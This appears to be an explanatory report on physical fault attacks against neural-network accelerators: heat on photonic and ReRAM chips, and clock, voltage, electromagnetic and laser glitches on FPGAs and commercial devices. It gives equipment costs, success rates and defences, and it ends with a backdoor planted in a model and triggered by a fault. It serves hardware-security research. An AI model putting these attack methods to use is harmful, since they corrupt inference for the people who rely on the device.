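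*Opto-ViT-v2* (2026) models the same problem in dense arrays of microrings. A ring's actual resonance is its intended value plus a fixed offset, random noise, and a thermal shift that depends on heating power and distance. The thermal shifts are correlated, so rings near the same hot spot tend to err in the same direction, and their errors don't cancel as random ones do. In the earlier example, a thousand one-unit errors in random directions shifted the sum by only about 32 units, but they would shift it by 1,000 if they were all in the same direction.

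An attacker can also exploit the same heat leakage deliberately. *Integrated Photonic AI Accelerators Under Hardware Security Attacks* (Göhring de Magalhães, Nicolescu and Nikdast, 2023) describes a circuit block on the same chip that runs heavy calculations to heat itself and the photonic components nearby. The block could come from an outside vendor or run infected software, and it doesn't need access to the accelerator's weights or controls. Because heat spreads, the attacker has little control over which components in the heated area malfunction. A processor running a heavy but legitimate workload would heat the area in much the same way, which may make the attack hard to prove afterwards.

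An attacker can be far more precise by misusing the accelerator's own heaters. The electronic controller connects to each optical component, and Göhring de Magalhães and colleagues identify this interface between electronics and photonics as a weak point that purely electronic security measures don't fully cover. Nishida and colleagues point out that someone with access to the heaters could tamper with every entry of the matrix. Because the heaters are there to set the weights, this attacker would effectively be rewriting them.

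A focused laser beam can heat a small spot on a chip, and engineers already use this technique to look for defects. Nishida and colleagues propose that an attacker could use it to shift the phase of light at any point along a waveguide. The attacker wouldn't need access to the heater controls but would need the chip within reach of the beam.

Nishida and colleagues argue that a temperature sensor beside the accelerator would detect a rise across the whole chip but could easily miss local heating. They class the 2023 attack by Göhring de Magalhães and colleagues as uniform heating, but a hot neighbour warms the nearest components most, so the attack falls somewhere between the two cases. Whether a sensor would detect it depends on where the sensor is.

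### What researchers have measured on chips

Nishida and colleagues made what they describe as the first measurement of a thermal fault attack on photonic hardware. They used an optical switch on a silicon chip. Two beams of equal power entered through separate waveguides, a phase shifter acted on one of them, and a coupler combined them and sent the light to two outputs. The switch is in effect the second half of an MZI. In normal use, changing the phase shifter's voltage moved the light completely from one output to the other.

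Optical circuits like this typically also have a heater near the coupler to correct small phase errors left over from manufacturing. When the team drove that heater as an attacker would, the switch's outputs swapped completely, so light went to the second output when the control voltage was set for the first, and vice versa.

The experiment shows that one ordinary heater can push a real device through the full range from correct to inverted. The device was not running a neural network, and the experimenters had access to the heater. The experiment does not show how an intruder would get that access.

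Hasegawa, Nishida and colleagues (2026), in *Resistance Evaluation of Photonic Cryptographic Circuits against Laser Fault Injection Attacks*, later aimed a laser at an MZI from outside the chip and changed the light passing through it. The circuit was designed for encryption, but accelerators use the same basic component. This makes the laser attack much more credible than in 2024, when it was only a proposal. Heat may not fully explain the effect, because a laser can also free electric charges in silicon, which change the refractive index too.

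### What simulated attacks do to a network

Measurements on single components show that phase errors can occur. Researchers have so far relied on simulation to find out whether these errors make the network give a wrong answer.

Göhring de Magalhães and colleagues simulated several MZI-based designs and compared the outputs under normal conditions with the outputs under attacks that they label black-hole, sinkhole, re-routing, hijacking and flooding. The names come from communication networks, where a black hole, for instance, is a node that sends traffic to a dead end. Both the power and the phase of the outputs changed visibly under attack. But the researchers didn't report the temperature or phase error behind each attack, and they didn't run a classifier, so the results can't be converted into a number of misclassified images.

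The accuracy figures in that paper come from earlier studies of natural variation, not attacks. One is a loss of up to 70% from phase errors caused by manufacturing differences and temperature. Another is a 5% loss when an accelerator warmed from 25 °C to 50 °C. The 5% loss seems surprisingly small for a 25-degree rise, which may be partly because matched MZI arms warm together.

Nishida and colleagues traced the fault's effect through to the classification in a simulated network. The network has three layers, uses 4-bit weights and classifies MNIST digits. The simulation also adds a little random noise to the optical signals. Without an attack, the network classified 97.8% of the digits correctly. The attacker could add a phase error of π at any single phase shifter. This is the largest possible error, because a larger shift brings the wave back towards its correct position in the cycle.

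The attack is untargeted. Random faults lowered average accuracy to 93.8%, and in the worst case it fell to 2.5%. In the paper's example, one fault changed the output intensities for an image of a 5 enough that the output for 7 was brightest.

*SafeLight* (Afifi, Thakkar and Pasricha, 2024) studied hardware trojans in an accelerator built from microrings. The accelerator is non-coherent, meaning that it carries numbers in the brightness of separate wavelengths and, unlike an MZI mesh, doesn't depend on interference between signals. When trojans compromised 10% of the rings and no protective measures were in place, accuracy fell by up to 7.49% in the least affected of several convolutional neural networks and by up to 80.46% in the most affected.

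The smaller worst loss for microrings doesn't show that they are less vulnerable than MZIs, because the two attacks differ in scale and access. The SecONN attack disturbed one component, while the SafeLight attack disturbed a tenth of them. SafeLight also requires someone to tamper with the chip during design or manufacture, whereas SecONN assumes a later attack on a normal chip. The spread in the SafeLight results is more informative than its upper end. Compromising the same proportion of rings caused a small loss in one network and a severe loss in another, so a chip's resistance to heat has to be reported for a specific network.

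### Why the average and the worst case are so far apart

In SecONN, a random fault lowers accuracy by four percentage points on average, and the most damaging fault lowers it by 95.3. If faults never improve accuracy, at most about 4% of them can be that damaging, because otherwise the average loss would exceed four points. At that limit, all the other faults would have no effect. The real distribution is probably less extreme, with many faults that each cause a small loss.

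Several things can make a fault harmless. An error of π leaves the power split of a balanced MZI unchanged. A phase shifter may carry very little light for a particular image, or the disturbed signals may contribute little to the final scores. For clear handwritten digits, the correct class also tends to score well above the others. To lower accuracy across the whole test, a fault has to cause errors on many images despite these effects.

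The worst accuracy was 2.5%, well below the 10% or so that random guessing among ten digits would achieve. This means the faulty multiplier consistently steered images away from their correct class. For an attacker who only wants wrong answers, this fault is better than a broken chip, and the owner may find it harder to recognise because the accelerator keeps producing answers.

Whether the average or the worst case is more relevant depends on what the attacker knows. Someone who heats the chip without knowing where it is vulnerable should expect roughly the average, about four extra errors per hundred images. The worst case applies to an attacker who can, in the paper's words, "somehow find a weak point", an ability that SecONN assumes without testing. A defender can't dismiss the worst case for that reason, and even the average could be unacceptable for a system that processes images all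 day in a public place.

### Work since 2024

In October 2025, the Osaka University group behind SecONN presented a study on detecting several thermal faults at once, which relaxes the assumption that only one phase shifter goes wrong. Nishida, Midoh and colleagues (2026) then moved from heaters to lasers in *PrometheusFree*, which describes laser faults that can make an optical neural network misclassify and a way to detect them during operation. Shiomi (2026) summarizes the group's simulations in *Simulation of Physical Attack Resilience in Optical Neural Networks* and reports that laser faults at random places were enough to cause misclassification. A laser attacker therefore doesn't need to know the chip's weak points to cause some errors, although random faults are a poor guide to how bad a well-placed one would be.

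None of the studies above heated a photonic accelerator while it was classifying images and counted the mistakes. The misclassifications were simulated separately from the chip measurements. The SecONN simulation simplifies the hardware in ways that could make its misclassification rate too high or too low. It treats manufacturing variation as negligible and puts the whole error in one phase shifter, but heat strong enough to shift a phase by π would probably warm the neighbouring shifters too. An attacker would then cause one large error and several small ones, which might do more damage but would also be easier to notice.

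The effect of the multiplier's size is also uncertain. Jahannia and colleagues argue that optical losses restrict a practical multiplier to about 4 by 4 unless the chip amplifies the light, and in a mesh that small each phase shifter affects a larger share of the matrix. But Nishida and colleagues cite a commercial design from Lightmatter with a 64-by-64 matrix. The average loss of four points in the simulated 16-by-16 multiplier may not hold at either size. *Roadmap on Neuromorphic Photonics* (2025) lists both thermal variation and hardware security among the challenges for accelerators built from MZIs. For an engineer the two largely overlap, because any design that keeps one heater's warmth away from the next waveguide also limits what a malicious neighbour can do, although it doesn't stop someone who controls the heater itself.

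## How can heat disturb accelerators built from resistive memory?

In resistive memory, or ReRAM, heat changes the conductances that represent a network's weights, so the accelerator multiplies by the wrong weights until the cells cool. A warm cell is also easier to overwrite, and an overwritten weight stays wrong until someone reloads it.

### How a crossbar multiplies

A ReRAM cell is a thin insulating layer between two metal electrodes. Writing to the cell grows or breaks a conductive filament, a microscopic thread through the insulator. The cell conducts well when the filament is complete ("on") and poorly when it is broken ("off"). Many designs also use conductance levels in between.

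As in the earlier two-device example, Ohm's law does the multiplying, and the currents in each column of the crossbar add up, by Kirchhoff's current law:

Iⱼ = Σᵢ Gᵢⱼ Vᵢ

Vᵢ is the voltage on row i, and Gᵢⱼ is the conductance of the cell where row i meets column j. A converter at the bottom of the column turns the total current Iⱼ into a digital number.

One cell usually can't hold a whole weight. *PHANTOM* (Bommana, Bishnoi and colleagues, 2026) simulates a design in which each cell has four levels, from 0 to 3, so an 8-bit weight takes four cells. To get the weight, the four levels are multiplied by 64, 16, 4 and 1 and added together. For example, a weight of 150 is stored as levels 2, 1, 1 and 2, because 128 + 16 + 4 + 2 = 150.

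### What warming does to a cell

The filament of an "on" cell behaves like a metal, so its resistance rises with temperature. An "off" cell behaves more like a semiconductor, so its resistance falls. *Performance Degradation of Nanofilament Switching Due to Joule Heat Dissipation* (Al-Mamun and Orlowski, 2020) explains that heat therefore brings the two states' resistances closer together and makes a wrong output more likely.

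Bommana and colleagues report measurements of this effect on a manufactured 32-by-32 crossbar. Between 27 °C and 127 °C, the "on" conductance fell from 190 to 150 nanosiemens and the "off" conductance rose from 15 to 20. Ten "on" cells in one column, each receiving 1 volt, would together pass 1,900 nanoamps at 27 °C and 1,500 at 127 °C. A converter calibrated for 190 nanoamps per cell would read the hot column as about eight cells instead of ten.

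Heat also speeds up the movement of atoms that makes and breaks filaments. *Thermal Heating in ReRAM Crossbar Arrays*, a review by Smagulova, Fouda and Eltawil (2022), describes an analytical model that predicts that warming a cell from 27 °C to 57 °C cuts the time needed to write to it by 40%. This also makes the cell easier to disturb. Stored levels drift over time at a rate that depends on temperature, and the in-between levels are the most vulnerable. Cooling the chip slows this drift but doesn't restore the original values.

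Simulated accuracy losses from heat vary widely. In one study that Smagulova and colleagues review, accuracy fell from 61.7% to 23.4% when rows of cells warmed from 67 °C to 87 °C. In another, warming from 27 °C to 127 °C reduced an image classifier's accuracy by 0.1 percentage points at a clock frequency of 100 megahertz and by three points at 1 gigahertz. The networks and cell models differed, so neither result gives a general figure for accuracy lost per degree.

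### NeuroHammer

Staudigl, Al Indari and colleagues (2021) proposed in *NeuroHammer* that an attacker could use heat to flip a stored bit they cannot access. The attacker repeatedly writes to a neighbouring cell, and some of the heat from each write reaches the target. During each write, the crossbar also applies half the write voltage to other cells in the same row and column to limit stray currents. This is normally too little to switch a cell, but a warm cell switches more easily, and repeated exposure can gradually flip it. The name refers to Rowhammer, which works through electrical disturbance instead of heat.

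The paper models the temperature of each cell as

Tᵢⱼ = T₀ + R_th × P × αᵢⱼ

Tᵢⱼ is the temperature of the cell in row i and column j, and T₀ is the ambient temperature. P is the power that the written cell turns into heat. R_th is that cell's thermal resistance, the number of degrees it warms per unit of power. αᵢⱼ is the fraction of the written cell's temperature rise that appears in cell ij.

As an invented example, if the surroundings are at 27 °C, R_th is 2 degrees per microwatt, and P is 100 microwatts, the written cell warms by 200 degrees. A neighbour with α = 0.1 warms by 20 degrees, to 47 °C, and a more distant cell with α = 0.02 warms by 4 degrees.

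Heat from several hot cells adds up. Pande, Chakrabarti and Chakravorty (2023) simulated a 3-by-3 array with cells 80 nanometres apart in *Thermal Crosstalk Analysis in RRAM Passive Crossbar Arrays*. The centre cell warmed by 18 degrees when it alone was switched on, and by about 100 degrees when all nine were on. Their equivalent of α could exceed 0.5 for immediate neighbours less than 160 nanometres apart, although they treat their values as indicative because materials vary.

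Staudigl and colleagues calculated α with a heat-flow model and used it in a circuit simulation of a 5-by-5 array. Flips took fewer writes when the surroundings were warmer and when the cells were closer together, over a range of 10 to 90 nanometres. All of the evidence came from simulation, and the cell model left out the random variation of real devices. The researchers left tests on physical crossbars to future work. They did not attack a neural network, but they discussed how flips might help an attacker take over a computer, as Rowhammer can.

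### Has anyone confirmed it on a physical array?

Experiments have confirmed that heat from one cell can disturb another, but the published follow-ups to NeuroHammer rely on simulation. *It's Getting Hot in Here* (Staudigl, Al Indari and colleagues, 2025) extended the simulated attack to crossbars with a transistor at every cell. Semiconductor Engineering's *NeuroHammer Attacks on ReRAM-Based Memories* describes a 2024 study in which the same group simulated a whole computer and used a single flipped bit to reveal a secret RSA key. That attack, too, targeted cryptography rather than a neural network.

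The best physical evidence comes from reliability research. Al-Mamun and Orlowski repeatedly switched one cell of a real crossbar and found that its neighbours performed worse, then recovered within minutes. Al-Mamun, Chakraborty and Orlowski (2023), in *Analysis of the Electrical ReRAM Device Degradation Induced by Thermal Cross-Talk*, tested cells that they had deliberately made fragile. Such a cell normally survived about 13 switching cycles before becoming unstable. Next to a heated cell, it survived an average of 4.8 cycles if the two shared a platinum electrode and 2.6 if they shared a copper one.

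Heat could also erase the bit stored in a neighbouring cell if that cell's filament was weak enough. *Electron Tunneling between Vibrating Cu Atoms in a Cu Filament* (2021) reports both permanent erasures and temporary ones, in which the filament recovered as it cooled. An abstract in StorageNewsletter's *R&D* describes thermal crosstalk in an array of working tantalum oxide memristors.

These results make NeuroHammer more plausible but do not demonstrate it. The cells in the erasure experiments were about 150 micrometres apart, more than a thousand times the largest spacing in the NeuroHammer simulation. They also had copper filaments instead of the oxygen defects that Staudigl and colleagues modelled, and the experimenters heated the cells slowly. Heat alone broke the weak filaments, whereas NeuroHammer needs heat and a partial write voltage together. Smaller spacing should strengthen the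 heat transfer, but it is hard to predict from such large cells how many writes it would take to flip a bit in a dense commercial array.

Joardar and Chakrabarty (2023), in *Attacking ReRAM-based Architectures using Repeated Writes*, doubt that the attack is practical. They argue that it needs temperatures above 100 °C, which might damage the chip before a bit flips. Yet Staudigl and colleagues simulated flips at an ambient temperature of 27 °C, so the objection makes sense only if it refers to the temperature inside the cells. But normal switching already heats the filaments in those cells to several hundred degrees. Joardar and Chakrabarty's own simulation doesn't test whether heat can cause flips, because it varied the electrical coupling between rows, not the flow of heat between cells. Wear is a better reason for doubt, since ReRAM cells survive a limited number of writes and the attacker's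 cell might fail before its neighbour flips.

### Sudden flips and gradual drift

A flip moves a cell to a different level, and the damage depends on the cell's place value in the weight. In the four-cell design above, a change from level 0 to level 3 alters the weight by 192 in the most significant cell and by 3 in the least significant. As in digital memory, a few flips in more significant cells could therefore do more harm than many flips in less significant ones.

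Drift usually changes each weight less but affects many weights at once. It can change which score is highest because chips warm unevenly and "off" cells don't weaken along with "on" cells. If heat instead reduced every score by 10%, the highest score would stay the highest. In the earlier example, "cat" scored 300 and "dog" 250. If the cells that produce the "cat" score are in a hot area and lose 20% of their current, "cat" drops to 240 and the network chooses "dog", although no stored bit has flipped.

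Small drifts can also build up into large ones. Joardar and Chakrabarty simulated an attack that exploits the partial voltage reaching other cells during writes, so it can affect cells far from the one being written. The resistance of one target cell hardly changed at 25 °C, but it drifted by 6.7% at 75 °C and by 30% at 100 °C. A cell that started in a more conductive state reached about 3.5 times its original resistance at 75 °C. Once a cell drifts far enough, a converter reads it as the next level, so the drift has the same effect as a flip.

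Ordinary use can cause drift without an attack. In the simulation by Pande and colleagues, heat transfer had a negligible effect for the first 10,000 inference cycles. After 200,000 cycles, it reduced the accuracy of the multiplication by an additional 8 to 23%, depending on how many cells were on. These percentages describe errors in a column's current, not misclassified images.

### A tenant that overheats its neighbours

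Bommana and colleagues studied an attacker who needs neither physical access nor write access to the victim's cells. Several customers share a ReRAM accelerator, and each has exclusive use of some of its tiles, which are blocks of 96 crossbars. The attacker is one of these customers and runs a workload designed to draw as much power as possible. The heat spreads to the victim's tiles and changes their conductances. The attack is untargeted, and they classify it as denial of service because it makes the victim's results unreliable.

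Three linked programs simulated the attack. The first calculated the power used by each tile, the second converted power into a temperature map, and the third changed the network's weights according to the temperature and measured accuracy. The targets were three image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. On a flat chip, the attack did the most damage when the attacker held 80% of the tiles and the provider did not inspect the attacker's inputs or weights.

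| Victim's network | Normal accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Attacker's tiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 93.14% | 54.57% | 164 |
| DenseNet40 | 86.92% | 17.76% | 272 |
| VGG8 | 85.90% | 81.61% | 56 |

VGG8 may appear more robust only because it was heated less. The simulated chip was larger for larger victim networks, so the attacker of VGG8 had far fewer tiles with which to produce heat. It warmed the victim by about 15 degrees, compared with more than 30 for the other two networks.

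The victim's accuracy fell significantly once the attacker held at least half the tiles, but a weaker attack also worked when two rings of the attacker's tiles surrounded the victim. In a chip with two stacked layers, a victim next to the heat sink usually lost less than five percentage points of accuracy, and a victim in the other layer lost more. Checking what customers run helped only if the checks were thorough. An attacker who could only feed unusual inputs to an ordinary model caused no measurable heating, but one who could also design the model caused substantial accuracy losses even if the model's weights looked normal.

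The physical measurements support the basic effect better than they support these accuracy figures, which come from simulation. Nobody ran the attack on a physical accelerator. Bommana and colleagues assumed that the ratio of "on" to "off" conductance falls by 50% between 27 °C and 127 °C, which is close to the 40% measured on the chip. But they modeled the whole change as a fall in "on" conductance, which drops by half in the simulation. On the chip it fell by about 21%, and a rise in "off" conductance accounted for the rest. The simulation may therefore exaggerate the errors in large weights.

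### Protecting the most important weights

The proposed defence moves part of the calculation out of the crossbar. After training, the customer gives each weight a sensitivity score,

S = Hᵢᵢ × wᵢ²

where wᵢ is the weight and Hᵢᵢ measures how sharply the network's error curves upward as that weight changes. A high score means that a disturbance to the weight would do a lot of harm. The accelerator stores the top 10% of weights in each layer as zero, a state that hardly drifts in the model, and a digital circuit adds the missing products. If a protected weight is 150 and its input is 1, the crossbar contributes 0 and the circuit adds 150.

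This restored accuracy to within one or two percentage points of normal in most of the CIFAR-10 tests and used about 6% more energy. It did not restore DenseNet40's accuracy when the attacker held 80% of the tiles. Recovery was also limited in the most severe arrangements on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes. The correction circuit adds 12.2% to the chip's area and 10.2% to its power if the design doesn't already include one. It works in parallel with the crossbar and adds no delay.

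Bommana and colleagues recommend temperature sensors for attacks too strong for this defence, with an alarm that sounds when the temperature rises by 25 degrees. A much lower threshold could cause false alarms when honest customers run ordinary networks. Smagulova and colleagues cite a simulation in which three such networks produced temperatures up to 17 degrees apart on the same chip.

### Other protections and their costs

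Moving cells apart reduces α, but doubling the distance between them in both directions quadruples the array's area, and high density is one of the main reasons to use ReRAM. Thicker or wider electrodes warm less for the same amount of heat. However, a more conductive electrode cools the hot cell by carrying heat to other cells. In experiments by Al-Mamun and colleagues, neighbours along the copper electrode were affected more than those along the platinum one, which was thinner and less conductive.

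Adding a transistor to each cell blocks the stray currents that make the partial write voltage necessary, but it also makes each cell much larger and complicates the wiring. Simulations by Staudigl and colleagues in 2025 suggest that the transistors don't eliminate NeuroHammer.

A memory controller can limit writes by delaying requests to hot areas until they cool. One such scheme in the review by Smagulova and colleagues roughly doubled the memory's expected lifetime, but it required extra hardware and slowed access to those areas. An accelerator that only runs trained networks rarely needs to rewrite its weights, so a strict limit would hardly affect it and would obstruct NeuroHammer. The limit would not stop the tenant who causes overheating, because that attack uses ordinary inference.

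**Thermal-aware placement.** Software can assign important weights to cool rows or share a hot tile's work with an idle one. In simulations, the first method raised accuracy by up to 39.2% and the second by 4.8 to 58%, compared with designs that ignored heat. The chip needs temperature sensors, and a tile reserved for cooling can't serve another customer. Bommana and colleagues note that these methods were designed to manage a single user's heat. On shared chips, they advise providers not to surround one customer's tiles with those of others and to limit the system to about 100 to 150 tiles, which limits how many customers can share it.

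Periodically rewriting the weights corrects lasting drift, but it uses power, wears out the cells and produces more heat. Training the network with simulated temperature errors can instead teach it to tolerate them. One method recovered more than 30 percentage points of accuracy on CIFAR-10 without rewriting the stored weights. Whoever does this extra training needs the training data and has to anticipate, in advance, the temperatures an attacker might cause.

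## What do clock, voltage, electromagnetic and laser faults do to digital accelerators?

A digital accelerator stores its weights as bits, so moderate warming doesn't shift them the way it shifts a conductance or a phase. But a digital circuit must finish each step of a calculation before the next clock tick. If a signal arrives late or the tick comes early, the circuit stores a wrong number. Clock and voltage glitches cause these timing errors, and electromagnetic pulses work at least partly the same way. A laser can change a bit directly.

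### Why a late signal becomes a wrong number

At each tick, or clock edge, small storage elements called flip-flops copy whatever value is at their inputs. Between one row of flip-flops and the next lies logic, such as an adder, and its output is correct only once the signals have passed through all the gates on their route. The output must also hold steady for a short time before the edge, known as the setup time. The circuit works as long as

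t_clk ≥ t_logic + t_setup

where t_clk is the time between two edges, t_logic is the time the slowest signal needs to get through the logic, and t_setup is the setup time. As an invented example, suppose these are 10, 8 and 1 nanoseconds, which leaves 1 nanosecond to spare. If one clock cycle lasts only 8 nanoseconds, or a drop in voltage slows the logic to 10, the flip-flops copy an unfinished result.

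The size of the error depends on the numbers in the calculation. Adding 1 to 127 turns 01111111 into 10000000, and the carry has to travel through all seven ones. If the clock edge comes when only the lowest four bits have settled, the stored result is 01110000, which is 112 instead of 128. Adding 1 to 126 involves no carry, so the same glitch might do no harm.

If a signal changes almost exactly at the clock edge, the flip-flop can hover between 0 and 1 before settling on either. Liu and colleagues compare this to a ball on top of a hill, which may roll down either side. So two identical glitches can have different results.

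### Four ways to disturb a chip

A clock glitch shortens one clock cycle. In *Fault Attacks on Secure Embedded Software*, Yuce, Schaumont and Witteman (2020) explain that the attacker can choose the cycle precisely but not the location, because the clock signal reaches the whole chip. The attacker also needs access to an external clock pin, which a chip that generates its own clock internally doesn't have.

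A voltage glitch briefly lowers the supply voltage across the whole chip, which slows the logic. Experiments that Liu and colleagues cite found that clock and voltage glitches produced identical faults. Overheating also slows the logic, but an attacker can't limit it to a single clock cycle. A higher clock frequency can make voltage and electromagnetic attacks succeed more often.

A small coil held close to the chip emits an electromagnetic pulse, which induces currents in the wiring underneath. The attacker can leave the chip's package closed. Researchers have proposed that the currents delay signals or disrupt flip-flops as these copy their inputs, and experiments suggest that both can happen in one attack. *On the Effect of Clock Frequency on Voltage and Electromagnetic Fault Injection* (2023) cautions that it is generally difficult to determine exactly why a fault attack succeeded.

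A laser beam frees electric charges along its path through a transistor. According to *SAT-based Formal Fault-Resistance Verification of Cryptographic Circuits* (2023), this lowers the voltage there and causes a brief current, which can switch a stored bit without any signal arriving late. The beam may also permanently damage the chip. Liu and colleagues cite an experiment that changed individual bits in chips with 45-nanometre features, though less freely than in older 90-nanometre chips.

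The table combines the comparison of precision and access by Yuce and colleagues with equipment prices that Liu and colleagues collected.

| Method | Area affected | Control over timing | Contact needed | Approximate equipment cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clock glitch | Whole chip | High | External clock pin | $50 to $600 |
| Voltage glitch | Whole chip | High | Supply pin | $50 to $600 |
| Electromagnetic pulse | Millimetres | High | Probe near the closed package | $4,000 to over $10,000 |
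| Laser | Micrometres | High | Opened package | $500 to over $50,000 |

Voltage attacks through software or from a co-tenant's circuit need neither contact nor equipment.

Liu and colleagues also list a typical success rate for each method: 1.4% for clock and voltage glitches, about 2% for electromagnetic pulses and nearly 100% for lasers. Each figure comes from a single experiment, and they cite another in which carefully timed clock glitches worked every time. The average time to a success is more informative because it also depends on how quickly attempts can be repeated. An attack that works 0.1% of the time but allows a thousand attempts a minute takes one minute on average, while an attack that works 1% of the time but allows only ten attempts a minute takes ten minutes.

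Laser experiments on neural networks have mostly used simple processors. All the laser attacks in the table by Hommes and colleagues targeted microcontrollers. Some changed bits in the weights as the processor loaded them from memory. This causes wrong answers more directly than disturbing the activation functions, the method used in the 2018 *DeepLaser* experiment.

### Glitches on FPGA accelerators

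In 2020, *Imperceptible misclassification attack on deep learning accelerator by glitch injection* reported clock-glitch attacks on a Xilinx FPGA running nine ImageNet classifiers. Without knowledge of the models, the attackers caused misclassification more than 98% of the time on eight of the nine, but they had to glitch 10% of the clock cycles used for computation. When they knew the model and the input images, glitching at most 1.7% of cycles was enough to make the widely used ResNet50 classifier misclassify every test image. The stored weights didn't change, so inspecting the model afterwards would reveal nothing wrong.

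*DeepStrike* (2021) caused voltage glitches using a circuit on the same FPGA as the victim. The victim was LeNet-5, a small classifier of handwritten digits, on a development board that stood in for a cloud machine. The attacker's circuit timed its strikes by the voltage fluctuations the victim produced. Ordoñez and Yang report in *Derailed* that accuracy fell by at most 14% in that experiment. They also cite a test in which a low supply voltage corrupted an FPGA's memory at a fault rate of 30%, but the network lost only 4.92% of its accuracy.

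Ordoñez and Yang needed far fewer faults in their own experiment, published in 2024, because they targeted the end of the calculation. They glitched the clock of an AMD FPGA that ran 8-bit versions of three ImageNet classifiers on AMD's standard accelerator design. In a preliminary test on 300 images, a single glitch at the most damaging moment reduced accuracy to 10% for ResNet50, 15% for MobileNetV2 and 20% for InceptionV1.

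In all three networks, faults did the most damage during the last fully connected layer, which calculates the class scores. Errors in the earlier, convolutional layers often disappear before reaching the output. ReLU removes errors in values that stay negative, and pooling layers, which shrink the data by summarising neighbouring values, can discard a faulty one. No ReLU or pooling layers follow the last fully connected layer to remove errors in the class scores.

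This is a good reason for defenders to protect the final scores first. Ordoñez and Yang suggest recalculating only selected outputs of the last layer, because repeating the whole computation two or three times takes too much time or hardware. But the last layer is not always the most vulnerable. Hommes and colleagues describe a voltage-glitch study on a microcontroller in which faults in early layers caused more misclassifications than faults in later ones.

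### Can a glitch choose the wrong answer?

The accelerator in *Derailed* calculates up to 16 class scores at the same time, so one glitch disturbs the scores of up to 16 neighbouring classes. Some of these scores rise and others fall. If one rises above all the other scores, the network predicts that class.

Ordoñez and Yang tested this on 30,000 images, about 30 from each of the 1,000 classes. They counted an attack as successful if the answer fell anywhere in the 16-class band they had chosen. The success rate was 93% for ResNet50, 92% for MobileNetV2 and 81% for InceptionV1. If answers were spread evenly over all 1,000 classes, only about 1.6% would fall in the band, so the glitch clearly influenced the network's answers. But the attacker could choose only the band, not a class within it. If the wrong answers were spread evenly over the band, each class would come up about 6% of the time.

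In *Precision Strike*, Malik, Aydin and Aysu (2025) attacked argmax, the final selection step, in a digit classifier on an FPGA. A single clock glitch during the score comparison made the circuit skip a class the attacker had chosen, even though all the scores were correct. In the earlier example with 300 points for "cat" and 250 for "dog", skipping "cat" would make "dog" the answer.

The attack succeeded 80 to 87% of the time and reduced accuracy from 94.7% to between 7.7 and 14.7%. Malik and colleagues also report that it did not cause images of other classes to be misclassified. The final accuracy therefore probably covers only images of the attacked class, since losing one digit out of ten should lower overall accuracy by only about ten percentage points. Subtracting the success rates from the original accuracy also gives the reported range, as 94.7 minus 87 is 7.7 and 94.7 minus 80 is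 14.7.

Malik and colleagues call this the first successful targeted misclassification attack on a convolutional neural network running on an FPGA. They use "targeted" in the looser sense, in which the attacker chooses which class to remove. The *Derailed* attack came closer to the stricter definition a year earlier, though it targeted a band of classes rather than a single one.

FPGA studies tend to assume that the attacker has privileged access to the clock, and *Derailed* is an example. The attacker needs no knowledge of the network, but the experimenters built the glitching circuit into the same FPGA as the accelerator, and the accelerator signalled to that circuit when each inference began.

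### Electromagnetic pulses on a commercial chip

Kučerák and colleagues tested the Intel Neural Compute Stick 2 under conditions closer to those facing someone who steals a finished device. They removed the stick's outer casing but left the chip in its package, and they had no access to the chip's internal design. They ran three ImageNet classifiers and delivered one pulse per trial, either during inference or while the device was idle with the model already loaded. After each pulse, they measured accuracy on 512 images. The table shows how many of the 256 trials in each row had each outcome.

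| Network and moment of the pulse | Accuracy within 1 point of normal | Accuracy changed by 1 to 50 points | Collapse until reload | Device hung |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, during inference | 146 | 1 | 61 | 48 |
| ResNet-50, during inference | 122 | 7 | 79 | 48 |
| VGG-11, during inference | 64 | 41 | 48 | 103 |
| ResNet-18, idle | 175 | 0 | 47 | 34 |
| ResNet-50, idle | 138 | 0 | 68 | 50 |
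| VGG-11, idle | 91 | 60 | 75 | 30 |

Across all 1,536 trials, 48% of pulses had no measurable effect, 20% hung the device, 7% changed accuracy moderately and 25% made accuracy collapse. The experimenters had chosen a location where pulses often changed accuracy and seldom hung the device, so these rates apply to an attacker who has already found a weak spot. When they aimed at 2,750 random points on the idle device, only three pulses (about 0.1%) caused a clear collapse.

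A stronger disturbance is not always more useful to an attacker. With a larger probe, strong pulses produced almost nothing but hangs, probably because they disrupted the parts of the chip that control execution and communication. Hangs were also more common when the stick processed several requests at once, as it might in real use, rising from about 25% to about 48% of trials in one comparison using ResNet-50.

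A hang is easy to notice, but after a collapse the device keeps returning answers as usual. Kučerák and colleagues recorded the full outputs of 22 collapses in ResNet-50. In 12 of them, the scores reached the largest values the chip could represent, and the chip gave the same answer for every image. That answer varied between collapses even though the pulse was the same, so the attacker could not choose it.

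The other ten collapses would be harder to spot from the outputs because the scores stayed in their normal range and the network still named about 350 classes, compared with about 640 before the pulse. About 23% of its answers matched those of the reloaded model.

The results for the idle device show that defenders need to do more than check a model when it loads, because the pulse corrupted something that stayed in use. The experimenters could not determine whether the damage was in the weights, the compiled instructions or the chip's settings. They also could not identify the most sensitive layers, because they could not time the pulses precisely enough.

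All the results come from one device, so the rates may differ on another. The experimenters also didn't run an equally long series of trials without pulses to rule out other causes. However, repeating one setting on another day gave nearly identical counts, so random drift is unlikely to explain the collapses.

The number format affects how much damage a pulse does, as the arithmetic of bit flips would suggest. In electromagnetic tests by Breier and colleagues, 8-bit and 4-bit integers, particularly the 8-bit ones, withstood single faults better than 32-bit and 16-bit floating-point numbers. But integer weights don't make a network immune. Hommes and colleagues cite another electromagnetic experiment, on an FPGA board, in which corrupted weights in sensitive layers reduced accuracy by up to 40%.

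### A fault that triggers a backdoor

The attack by Hommes and colleagues lets the attacker choose which wrong answer the model gives, which fault attacks usually don't allow. The attacker first plants a backdoor in the model by tampering with its training data or editing its weights. The trigger is a particular value inside the network that only a physical fault should produce.

Hommes and colleagues tested this on a common microcontroller, the ARM Cortex-M4, which runs the network in software, rather than on a dedicated accelerator. The fault changed a single byte, either in the input image as the processor copied it or in a feature map, the grid of activations that a layer produces. Such a fault did not affect the accuracy of an ordinary model, so the damage comes from the earlier tampering, which the fault only activates.

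In these tests, the backdoor worked every time the fault succeeded, so the attack's success rate was the same as the fault's, which the table lists.

| Where the fault occurred | Images | Electromagnetic pulse | Voltage glitch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input image | Handwritten digits | 34.3% | 32.2% |
| First convolutional layer | Handwritten digits | 20.2% | 99.9% |
| Second convolutional layer | Handwritten digits | 17.8% | 100% |
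| One multiply instruction in the second layer | Handwritten digits | 13.0% | Not reported |
| Second convolutional layer | Small colour photographs | 5.8% | 100% |

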